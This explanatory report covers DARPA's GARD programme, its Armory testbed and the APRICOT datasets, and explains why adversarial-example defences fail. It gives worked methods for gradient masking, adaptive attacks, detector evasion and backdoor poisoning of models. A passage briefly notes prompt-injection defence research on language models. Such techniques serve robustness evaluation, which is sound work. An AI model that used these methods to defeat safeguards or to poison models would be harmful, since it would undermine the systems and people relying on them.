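IBM started ART before GARD and, according to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made [ART] better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). The lists published by DARPA, DOT&E and the magazine include the University of Chicago but don't describe its contribution.

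Draper described a similar division of labour in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*. He said that GARD had about 15 partners, and that universities had developed most of the algorithms it offered through ART, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six did most of the testing and evaluation.

### Did GARD have a red team?

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. In a programme like GARD, it would study each submitted defence and write attacks tailored to it.

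*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows the work involved. The researchers chose thirteen published defences and read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable despite its inventors' tests. They then developed attacks based on those suspicions and measured the defence's robustness again. They discovered only afterwards that some of the defences failed in similar ways. They stressed that they were judging the original evaluations and did not claim that the ideas behind the defences had no merit.

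No public account names any of the five organisations as the red team. The Government Evaluator and the evaluation contractor were the obvious candidates, because they ran the tests and supplied the attacks. *DARPA and IBM are ensuring that anyone can protect their AI systems*, an item on a security forum, mentions "red and blue team tools" that IBM researchers worked on for GARD. These tools are software for people who attack and defend models, and working on them doesn't show that IBM was the red team. Google's Self-Study repository let researchers practise on weak defences, not on the ones that GARD's teams submitted.

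There is better evidence that the evaluators intended to attack each defence individually. After the June 2020 scenarios, Armory's documents for 2021 and early 2022 announced adaptive attacks on defences for speech, video, satellite images and street scenes, but did not name who would write the attacks.

Armory's developers also wrote a short tutorial on adaptive attacks, which covers three techniques:

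- writing a custom attack;
- replacing the gradient function, which helps when part of a defence blocks the attacker's calculation;
- building a proxy model, a stand-in on which the attacker prepares the attack before using it on the real model.

The examples are deliberately simple. Armory's tutorial refers readers to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* for a fuller treatment, so the developers evidently knew what a serious evaluation required.

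By October 2022, most announcements of adaptive attacks were gone from Armory's scenario documents, and only those for image classification and speaker identification remained. The developers reorganised the scenarios and shortened many descriptions at the same time, so the change may only be editing and is not evidence that the evaluators stopped running such attacks.

The public record does not show whether anyone wrote an attack against each submitted defence. Armory's repository has configuration files for attacks on undefended models and on models with baseline defences, but no folder of attacks on individual teams' submissions. The evaluators may have written such attacks and kept them private. DARPA required the evaluation contractor to deliver the results of its tests on the teams' work, but a score alone does not show whether a defence withstood a determined attacker or only a standard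 attack program run with its default settings.

### The rule that attacks had to be published

DARPA's solicitation said that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defences, and that performers were not to develop novel attacks to advance their research. On one reading, this rule forbids a red team altogether. If too few published attacks existed for a team's proposed work, the government would negotiate changes to that work.

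DARPA did not explain the rule, but it has practical advantages. Every team can be tested against the same published attacks, and outsiders can repeat the tests. The rule also prevented money meant for defences from being spent on developing new attacks on machine learning.

DARPA did not allow defence teams to develop attacks, which fitted badly with some of its other requirements. It wanted defences against physical attacks, but observed that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio, so a team that wanted to test an audio defence against one would have had to invent it. DARPA also required defence teams to identify the breaking points of their algorithms, which is difficult without developing attacks.

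How much the rule forbids depends on what counts as a novel attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Nobody can publish an attack on a defence that does not exist, so a strict reading of the rule excludes every adaptive attack on a new GARD defence. On a looser reading, an evaluator may adjust a published method to the defence. Armory's developers evidently preferred the looser reading, since they announced adaptive attacks from the first year.

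*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), published in the same month as the solicitation, argues that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, even if they are the best available. Earlier researchers had tuned those attacks against earlier defences, so the attacks may work poorly or fail on a new one. Withstanding them is therefore only a minimum requirement for a defence.

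Their typical example is gradient masking, in which a defence interferes with the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness. A defence might, for instance, round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the defence gets a high score. Yet a slightly larger change, still within the budget, can push the pixel to the next level, and altered images that fool the classifier may be as common as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find these images by calculating the gradient as if that step were absent.

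Gradient masking also complicates DARPA's schedule of attacker strength. A transfer attack does not use the defended model's gradient, so it may be more effective than a standard white-box attack against a defence that masks gradients. Moving from transfer to white-box attacks therefore makes the test harder only if the attacker uses the extra knowledge well.

Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the defender also finishes before the attacker starts, and the attacker gets another turn if the defender then changes the defence. GARD's advance notice partly reversed this order, because teams could finish their defences after learning about the attacks. If the teams revised their defences between evaluations, the evaluators would have needed new attacks for each team about twice a year.

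Another problem with DARPA's scoring is that the percentile rule applied to the results "for a given attack". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image. Suppose a defended model correctly classifies 90 of 100 unaltered images. One attack makes it fail on 30 of those 90, and another on a different 30. The model is 60% accurate under each attack, but only 30% accurate if the attacker can choose the more effective attack for each image.

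If the undefended model is 90% accurate without an attack and 10% accurate in every test under attack, the DFOM is

- (60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.625 for each attack separately;
- (30 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.25 for the attacker who can choose.

The defence comfortably meets the Phase 1 target of 0.3 in the separate tests but misses it in the combined one. DARPA planned to combine attacks in Phase 2, which could have addressed this problem, depending on how the evaluators combined them.

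Researchers who defend language models have since raised the same objection about their own field. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue against testing such defences only with a fixed set of attack texts or a weak automated search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers malicious instructions hidden in the material that Google's Gemini models read. It describes non-adaptive tests as useful for a baseline but likely to miss what a resourceful attacker would do.

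GARD's evaluation contractor had to add new attacks as researchers published them, and adapt them to the scenarios where necessary. Armory's files show that the list grew. Evaluation 5 included Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack that makes a model mislabel a few test images chosen by the attacker. Evaluation 6 added Sleeper Agent, which plants a backdoor without giving any training image a false label. Evaluation 7 added four attacks that plant backdoors in object detectors, for example to make the detector miss an object. For the street scenes, the developers also customised patch attacks so that the patch's shape and colours would fit each scene.

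This answers the worry that GARD would test its defences only against the attacks of 2019, but it answers the objection about adaptive attacks less well. DARPA's examples of adaptation were moving an attack into the physical world and running it under black-box conditions, which fit the attack to a scenario and not to a particular defence. Waiting for new publications does not help much either, because outsiders can only publish an attack on a new GARD defence once they know how it works, and by then the team may already have its score.

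In DARPA's announcement of the tools, Draper compared GARD with cryptography, where technology improves because its developers let other people try to break it. He told the Open Source Initiative that all of GARD's research was public, so outsiders were free to invent attacks that the performers could not. He also doubted that anyone could find one defence that would be "perfect forever", and wanted developers to be able to install better defences as they appeared. That is a sensible way to maintain software, but it makes a numerical milestone harder to interpret, because a team that passes one evaluation may fail against the next published attack.

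## How did the shared testbed and the public datasets work?

Draper wanted outsiders to try to break GARD's defences, so they needed the programme's tests as well as its research papers. Armory, the testbed, is free software that runs a complete evaluation from one text file, so an outside researcher could repeat a test that GARD's evaluators had run.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The text file is called a configuration file, and it names every part of the test. One of the shortest comes from the checks that Armory's developers ran on their own software. It attacks a small classifier of handwritten digits:

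| Part of the file | Setting in this example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in batches of 64 |
| Model | A small network that the developers had already trained |
| Defence | None |
| Attack | ART's Fast Gradient Method, white-box, with ε = 0.2 |
| Metrics | Accuracy, and the largest change to any pixel |
| Scenario | Image classification |
| System | Which container to use, whether to use a graphics processor, where to save the results |

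The user starts the test with a single command. Armory then launches a Docker container, an isolated software environment with its own copy of every program the test needs. Laboratories with different computers can therefore run the test with the same versions of those programs.

Inside the container, Armory loads the dataset, first downloading it from Two Six's public storage if it is not already there. The repository lists a checksum for each file, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. A changed or damaged file will no longer match its checksum. Armory then loads the model and adds the defence if the configuration file names one.

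For each batch, the model classifies the original images, the attack alters them, and the model classifies the altered versions. The Fast Gradient Method makes its alteration in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss L. Here ε is a fifth of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see, but a person can still read the digit.

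At the end, Armory saves the metrics and its own version number in an output file and removes the container. If users have modified and rebuilt the software, the version number includes an identifier for the code they started from, according to Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Calculating DARPA's scores takes three such runs. The first, without a defence, gives N, the accuracy on clean inputs, and P, the accuracy under attack. A second run with the baseline defence gives B, and a third with the new defence gives M. Only the defence needs to change in the configuration file between runs.

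Armory's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed* explains that models, datasets and test scripts can also come from outside code repositories. A research team could therefore test its own defence without first adding it to Armory. To find out why a test had failed, users could open the container and work inside it.

### The common interface

Researchers build models with different software libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and code written for one does not work with another. Without a common format, they would have to rewrite each attack for every library. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) avoids this with a wrapper, a layer of code around the model that offers the same functions whichever library the model uses. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists nine libraries whose classifiers ART can wrap.

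Three of the wrapper's functions matter most here:

- "predict" returns the model's scores for an input;
- "loss_gradient" returns the gradient that an attacker needs;
- "fit" trains the model.

An attack has a "generate" function, which takes images and labels and returns altered images. This function calls "predict" and "loss_gradient" and does not depend on how the model computes its outputs, so the same attack can run on a PyTorch model and a TensorFlow model.

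Defences have standard forms too. A defence that cleans up the input takes an image and returns a cleaner one. Armory's JPEG defence, for instance, converts the model's input to ordinary pixel values, compresses the picture and converts it back. A defence against poisoning can take a training set and return a list that marks each example as clean or poisoned. ART also lets developers combine defences, such as adversarial training with a clean-up step and a detector of suspicious inputs.

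Armory's developers built all their attacks and defences on ART's versions, so a user could swap one for another by editing a few lines of the configuration file. Relying on ART slowed the software somewhat. ART accepted data only as NumPy arrays, a general format for numbers in the Python programming language, so the software kept converting data between the model's own format and NumPy. The developers acknowledged this inefficiency and expected later versions of ART to fix it.

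### What Armory could test

A scenario in Armory combines a task with data, a threat model and suitable metrics. Armory's list covers these main types:

| Type of data | Tasks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Classification; object detection; land classification from radar and optical images | Overhead photographs, small everyday photographs, satellite images, photographs with patches, simulated streets |
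| Audio | Speaker identification; speech recognition | LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech |
| Video | Recognising actions; tracking one or several pedestrians | UCF101, with 13,320 clips of 101 actions; simulated streets |
| Poisoned training data | Classification of images and sounds; object detection | Traffic signs, overhead photographs, small everyday photographs, spoken commands |

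The metrics for some tasks measure more than the number of right and wrong answers. In object detection, Armory can separately count objects that the model misses, objects it reports that are not there and objects it labels wrongly. A defence could reduce one kind of error and increase another, and average precision alone would not show this.

In one attack on speech recognition, the attacker tries to make the transcript mean the opposite of what the speaker said while changing few words, for example by inserting a "not". This would barely change the word error rate, so the developers added a measure of whether the transcript still follows from the speaker's words.

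Armory supplies picture and sound triggers for backdoor attacks. The pictures include bullet holes, a peace sign and a "baby on board" sign, and the sounds include a car horn, a whistle and clapping. In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct but alters the images slightly, which makes the poison harder to find by inspection. Configuration files for spoken commands vary the poisoned share from zero to 30%, so evaluators could see how much poison a defence tolerates.

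The poisoning tests also include two controls. A "random filter" removes training examples at random (30% by default), and a "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned ones. A real filter should do better than the random one, and no filter can find more poison than the perfect one. Having both controls makes a result easier to interpret than a ratio to a single baseline. A filter that only matches the random one has probably found nothing, whatever its DIBD.

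### Repeatable tests and comparable scores

Without a shared testbed, readers had to reconstruct the details of a test to check its published result. Armory's configuration file contains most of those details. Users can also fix the random starting values, which affect training and many attacks.

Two teams can use the same ε and mean different things by it, so a shared ε is not enough to compare their defences. For example, one team may shrink the images before the attack while another does not, or one may measure brightness from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 255. Armory prevents this by preparing each dataset in one fixed way. Since version 0.12, a team that wants to resize or rescale the images has to do it inside the model. The attack always works on the same images, and Armory measures the size of the alteration on those.

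The repository also contains configuration files for running an attack at a series of perturbation sizes or patch sizes. These runs could produce the curve of accuracy against attack strength that Dong and colleagues recommended. The processor times in Armory's logs could show whether a team had gained robustness by making its model much slower.

The data are also public, so none of this depends on goodwill between laboratories. Armory's *Dataset Licensing* lists open licences for APRICOT, DAPRICOT and the simulated streets. But if the configuration file specifies a poor attack, every laboratory that runs it will get the same misleading score.

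### Why an interchangeable attack is not an adaptive one

ART's attacks use only the wrapper's functions, so they work on any wrapped model but are not adapted to how a particular defence works. If a defence masks its gradient, "loss_gradient" may return only zeros. The attack then usually fails, and Armory's output looks the same as it would for a robust model.

The configuration file has an entry for the attacker's knowledge, which can be set to "white" for white-box. This setting describes the attack but does not make it adaptive. The example configuration for APRICOT also uses "white", although the attack consists of photographs taken in 2019.

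So somebody has to write an attack for the defence under test. Armory made this fairly easy because users could put the attack in a separate file and name it in the configuration. The developers' three tutorials show how to do this. Each attacks a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

The simplest tutorial extends a standard attack called projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times and keeps the alteration within the budget. The new version picks one wrong label, takes 20 steps towards it and checks whether the classifier makes a mistake. If not, it tries the next wrong label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine wrong labels and the attack may take up to 180 steps. Targeting each label in turn helps when moving away from the right label doesn't fool the classifier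 but moving towards a particular wrong one does.

Another tutorial shows how to attack a randomised defence, which blanks out a random rectangle covering half of the image before the model classifies it. A gradient calculated for one rectangle is a poor guide, because the defence will choose a different rectangle next time. The attack therefore makes 100 copies of the image, blanks out a random rectangle in each and calculates the gradient of the average error. Each step takes roughly 100 times as much computation, but the resulting alteration tends to work wherever the rectangle falls.

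The remaining tutorial covers rounding, the earlier example of gradient masking. The defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 1/256, and the attacker copies the model's weights into a proxy model that skips this step. Rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/512, or about 0.002. The attacker may move it by 0.031, almost 16 times as far, so nearly all of the alteration survives the rounding.

Each of these attacks takes only a few dozen lines of code. It is harder to work out which step of the defence to average over or leave out, and the tutorials give the answer because the same people wrote the defences. A research team's defence may have several interacting parts, and the evaluator has to find out which of them is stopping the attack and whether it would also stop a better attack.

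### APRICOT: patches in real photographs

Armory's attacks on digital images assume that the attacker can edit what the camera has recorded. To find out how well printed patches work, nine researchers at MITRE built APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context), a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. According to *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), it is the first public dataset of physical adversarial patches in real scenes.

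The patches attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Most earlier patches made a detector miss or mislabel a real object, but APRICOT's patches make it report an object that is not there. Such a patch on a road could make a self-driving car brake for an imaginary car.

The MITRE team chose three object detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, Microsoft's collection of photographs of everyday objects. The team chose ten COCO classes as targets: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They made one round patch and one square patch for each combination of detector and class, for a total of 60 patches.

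To make a patch that would survive printing and photography, they used a method called Expectation over Transformation. They looked for

p̂ = arg min over p of the average, over images x and transformations t, of L(f(t(x, p)), y′)

Here p is the patch, f is the detector and y′ is the target class. The transformation t pastes the patch into the image x at a random place, size and rotation, and L measures how far the detector is from reporting the target there. A patch that does well on average should also work from camera positions the attacker did not foresee. (Armory's tutorial on random rectangles uses the same idea against a defence.) The team updated each patch 500 times.

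The team printed the patches ten inches wide on matte card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed them with mobile phones, each taking three patches to at least five public places. The photographs vary in distance, light and angle, and the card is bent in about a quarter of them. The patch usually covers about 2% of the picture. The team used six patches for development and 54 for testing, with different photographers for each group.

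A patch counted as successful if the detector reported an object at roughly its position with a confidence above 0.3. The team recorded separately whether this was the target object or any object at all. They had also pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images for comparison. The table shows the results for patches tested on the detector they were designed for:

| Detector | Target object, digital | Target object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
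|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printed patches were much less reliable than digital ones, partly because they usually covered less of the image and larger patches work better. About 94% of the photographed patches covered less than a tenth of the image, compared with 34% of the digital ones. Among patches this small, those designed for Faster R-CNN produced the target object in 7% of digital tests and 15% of photographs. But the rate of producing any object was still lower in photographs by about half or more on all three detectors. Even in this group, the photographed patches were mostly smaller than the digital ones, so the comparison is imperfect.

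Patches sometimes worked on detectors they were not designed for. Photographed patches designed for SSD produced their target on Faster R-CNN 14% of the time, compared with 6% on SSD itself. But no photographed patch designed for either of the other detectors produced its target on SSD.

The rates for any object deserve some caution. The detectors often reported square patches as televisions, books or kites, and round ones as kites, umbrellas or frisbees. A brightly coloured card without an adversarial pattern might cause some of the same mistakes, and the paper gives no fooling rate for such a card.

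The team used random noise as a control in their patch-detection test. They trained a detector on ordinary COCO images with adversarial patches pasted in, and it found the photographed patches with an average precision of 0.943 (1 is perfect) on a lenient measure of position. When they trained it with patches of random noise instead, it scored 0.936. Apparently the detector could find a patch by its shape, colour and busy texture, without recognising anything adversarial.

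This helped defenders only against patches that looked like APRICOT's. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker with access to the patch detector could probably evade it, or could make patches with colours and textures closer to those of a natural scene. They also tried methods that learn only from ordinary images and flag whatever looks unusual. One flagged regions that a model had difficulty reconstructing, and it produced false alarms on foliage.

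### Why printed patches cannot test a new defence adaptively

APRICOT's patches date from the summer of 2019, before GARD's planned start, so nobody could have designed them to get past the programme's defences.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) proposes a defence that detects patches and uses APRICOT to evaluate it against physical attacks. The paper also introduced APRICOT-Mask, which marks the exact pixels each patch covers, whereas APRICOT had supplied only a box around each patch. The photographs can show whether the defence finds patches in real light and at real angles, but not whether it would find a patch designed to escape it, because the patches are two years older than the defence.

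A failure on APRICOT is therefore more informative than a success. A defence that can't handle patches made without any knowledge of it is unlikely to handle stronger ones. If it succeeds, it may be robust, or it may have learned what these patches look like. Using separate patches for development and testing reduces that risk only a little, because the MITRE team made all 60 with the same method.

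According to Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, most of the testbed's ready-made attacks include both an original and an altered version of each input, but APRICOT has no photographs of the same scenes without the patch. Evaluators can measure how well a detector finds ordinary objects in the photographs, but they have no matching N for the DFOM. They would have to estimate N from other images, or score only how often the patch makes the detector report the target object, which should rarely happen at that spot without a patch.

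Like a printed patch, Armory's ready-made alterations of overhead photographs, speech and video are not adaptive, because they were designed for particular undefended models. But an evaluator can replace them with new ones calculated in the same scenario, which takes computer time but no printing.

### Green screens and simulated streets

DAPRICOT, the version of APRICOT with green screens, makes this possible for patches in real scenes. Its 1,215 photographs show 15 scenes, each with every combination of three shapes of green board, three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Armory groups the photographs in threes that show the same board from different angles, so evaluators can check whether an attack still works when the viewpoint changes.

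To attack a defence, the evaluator starts with an arbitrary pattern. The software fits it to the board's outline in the photograph, adjusts its colours to the recorded light and gives the resulting picture to the defended model. It then calculates how to change the pattern to bring the model closer to the desired mistake, and repeats the process. The *Overview* in the documentation for HEART, a later extension of ART, compares this to training a model, except that the pattern changes while the model's weights stay fixed.

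In a December 2021 press release, DARPA credited APRICOT with letting users "project things in 3D". This probably refers to DAPRICOT, because it does not fit APRICOT's original photographs, which show printed cards.

GARD's other optimisable datasets come from CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. They show streets from ground level and from above, and include still images and video. The simulator supplies the exact distance for every pixel, which would be hard to measure in a real street. Each scene contains a green screen, for which the evaluator can calculate a new patch in the same way. In the videos, the patch's pattern has to stay the same from frame to frame, as a printed one would, while its apparent shape changes as the camera moves.

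| Dataset | Scene | Patch | Can the attacker adapt the patch to a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Photographed | Printed | No |
| DAPRICOT | Photographed | Added by computer | Yes |
| CARLA datasets | Simulated | Added by computer | Yes |

The evaluators gave up some physical realism for this. A patch added by computer is not affected by a printer's limited range of colours, a bent card or an unrecorded reflection. This may make the attack stronger than a printed one, which is the safer error when testing a defence. CARLA's streets, cars and pedestrians are artificial as well, so a good score there shows only that a defence works in the simulator.

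The tests that let the attacker change the depth data were less realistic. A real attacker can print any colours on a flat sheet of paper, but would need a shaped object or some way to interfere with the sensor to make it measure an arbitrary pattern of distances.

The street-level still-image sets were small, with 31 images for development and 30 for testing. The patches covered at most 1% of each test image. DARPA had wanted scores over many random samples, but it is hard to draw many different ones from 30 images.

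A patch can be weak even when it is calculated for the right model. The software that fits the pattern into the scene may interrupt the gradient. Armory offered one patch attack for which the fitting step passes the gradient through and another for which it does not. In one run listed in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, 2,000 steps of optimisation lowered a detector's average precision only from 0.76 to 0.68. Such a small loss might mean that the detector was robust, that the patch was too small to affect objects elsewhere in the street, or that the search had stopped at a bad pattern. HEART's developers advise users to watch the error during the search. An attack without a limit on its strength should in theory always reduce accuracy to zero, so when it does not, the attack may be faulty.

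## Why do defences that pass a test later fail?

An attack program searches for adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. If it finds none, either there are none or the program missed them, and the accuracy score is the same in both cases. Many published defences scored well only because they made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, and a better search later found them.

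The two sides also have unequal tasks. An attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

### How a defence hides adversarial examples

Defences usually hide adversarial examples by gradient masking, as in the earlier example of rounded pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three ways in which a defence's design can spoil the gradient, with a remedy for each:

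| What happens to the gradient | Typical cause | The attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing or wrong | A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or numerical error | Approximate that step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient |
| It changes at random | The defence alters the image or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| It shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous | The defence passes the image through a network again and again | Search only among images that the repeated step leaves unchanged |

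The first remedy has a long name, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, but the idea is simple. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function g and then classifies it with a network f, so that the output is f(g(x)). The cleaned image has to look much like the original, or the classifier would stop working, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real g to see what the defence does, but calculates the gradient as if g had returned its input unchanged:

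∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so it needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples. Armory's tutorial dropped its very fine rounding, but the same shortcut made the attack many times less effective or useless against some of the defences in *Obfuscated Gradients*.

Averaging works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker can estimate

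∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

by drawing t many times, as Armory's attack on random rectangles did.

Gradient masking often leaves traces in the test results. The paper lists five:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful;
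- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.

An attacker with more steps, knowledge or budget can always do at least as well as one with less, so any of these results means the attack is working badly. Armory's runs at a series of perturbation sizes would help reveal the last two. But a defence can mask its gradient without producing any of these results.

### A worked example

A defence can defeat a standard attack without changing a single decision of the classifier. Take a classifier with three labels and an image of a cat. To keep the arithmetic short, let the attacker change only one number in the image, by an amount δ of at most 0.1. The classifier's scores are

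- cat: 2.0 − 5δ
- dog: 1.5 + 5δ
- lorry: −1.0

The classifier correctly outputs "cat" when δ = 0. When δ = 0.1, the scores for cat and dog are 1.5 and 2.0, so it outputs "dog".

A standard attack looks for this error by increasing the cross-entropy loss. It first turns the scores z into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the loss is −log p for the correct label. At δ = 0 the probabilities are 0.60 for cat, 0.37 for dog and 0.03 for lorry. The gradient of the loss is

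(p_cat − 1) · (−5) + p_dog · 5 = 3.8

This is positive, so the attack increases δ and soon fools the classifier.

Now the defender multiplies all the scores by 1,000. The highest score is still the highest, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image. But the probability of "dog" is now about exp(−500), which has 217 zeros after the decimal point. A computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to 0 and the probability of "cat" to 1. Both terms of the gradient are zero, so the attack stays at its starting point. The test counts the image as robust, although δ = 0.1 still changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog".

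The attacker can divide the scores by 1,000 again, or use a loss that does not depend on their scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed one, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the factor cancels.

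| | Original scores | Scores × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.60 | 1 |
| Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 3.8 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Gradient of the DLR | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Answer at δ = 0.1 | Dog | Dog |

Published defences have had the same fault. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. A 100-step attack achieved little until they divided the scores by a constant.

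Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network in a way that inflated its scores. The course notes *Class 3* give an average score of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. An attack that scaled the scores back down fooled the distilled network 96.4% of the time. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distillation stopped previously published attacks, but their three new attacks found an adversarial example for every image.

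### Audits of detectors and conference defences

By 2017 some researchers had turned from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Some used a second neural network, while others looked for statistical differences between natural and altered images.

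The first tests used an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Even then, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their developers had believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten was a separate network that gave an image a positive score D(x) if it looked adversarial. It caught 98% of adversarial handwritten digits made by an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the detector with the digit classifier to make a single classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial". The score for this label was

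(D(x) + 1) · (the classifier's highest score for any digit)

If the highest digit score is positive, the eleventh label wins exactly when the detector flags the input. Any attack that makes the merged classifier report a wrong digit therefore also evades the detector. A standard attack on the merged classifier succeeded every time, with alterations on average only about 10% larger than those needed without a detector.

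The hard part was finding a suitable formula for the attack. The attack has to balance the size of the alteration against progress towards the wrong label, which it can't do if the score varies by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious formula often made a detector look much more robust than it was. An evaluator who knew everything about a defence and tailored an attack to it could therefore still overrate it.

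A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients* covered defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The audit included all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. (Some developers had recommended combining their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.)

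The 55% figure came from a defence for handwritten digits. In theory an attack could reduce it to zero, but imperfections in the defence's components prevented this.

The two defences that did not obscure the gradient both used adversarial training. The Madry defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which did not invalidate the claims made for it. The other kept 15% against attacks limited to half as much perturbation.

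### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

After these audits, more developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. New defences still failed, so ignoring adaptive attacks was not the only problem.

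An audit of thirteen defences found that all were substantially less accurate under attack than claimed, even though their developers had tested almost all of them adaptively. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The auditors offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of every defence. All but one team replied, and those who did acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The auditors used existing techniques. Developers had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had built attacks with many parts, which were hard to debug. The auditors' successful attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' and usually followed the gradient of a well-chosen loss.

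Complicated defences were vulnerable to simple attacks too. When a defence combines several components, one or two often provide all the protection, and the attacker can concentrate on those. To evade a detector, an attacker can pick a natural image from another class and alter the target image until an inner layer of the network responds to both in nearly the same way. The detector is then unlikely to flag the altered image.

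A defence called k-Winners-Take-All is designed to make the gradient useless to an attacker. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the scores jump. For such cases the auditors recommend trying black-box methods even when the attacker has a copy of the model, because those methods need only the model's final outputs.

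The audit also found that adversarial training combined with a new defence was often weaker than adversarial training alone. If the new defence blocks the attack used in training, the model is never trained on strong adversarial examples. In GARD, a strong attack could therefore show that a team's addition had weakened the Madry defence, with a DIBD below 1, while a weak attack might show an improvement.

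### Testing the attack instead of the defence

Until 2022, the usual way to show that an evaluation was poor was to break the defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed checking the attack first, by planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it. The procedure for each test image is as follows:

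1. Make randomly altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and at least one right at its edge.
2. Pass the copies through the defended network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with one trained to answer "inside" or "edge", and skip the image if the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image, which the network labels "inside".

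The copy at the edge gets a different label and lies within the budget, so at least one adversarial example exists. A good attack should nearly always find one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images. They also ran a random search as a control, because passing the test means little if random search does about as well as the attack.

They ran the test twice for detectors, because an attack that ignored the detector might pass by luck. The attack had to find an altered image that the detector accepted in one version, and one that it rejected in the other.

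Researchers applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed it. In one case, the developers' attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images because a programming error let part of the network keep adjusting itself while the attack was running. Fixing the error and increasing the attack from 20 steps to 75 raised its score on the test to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

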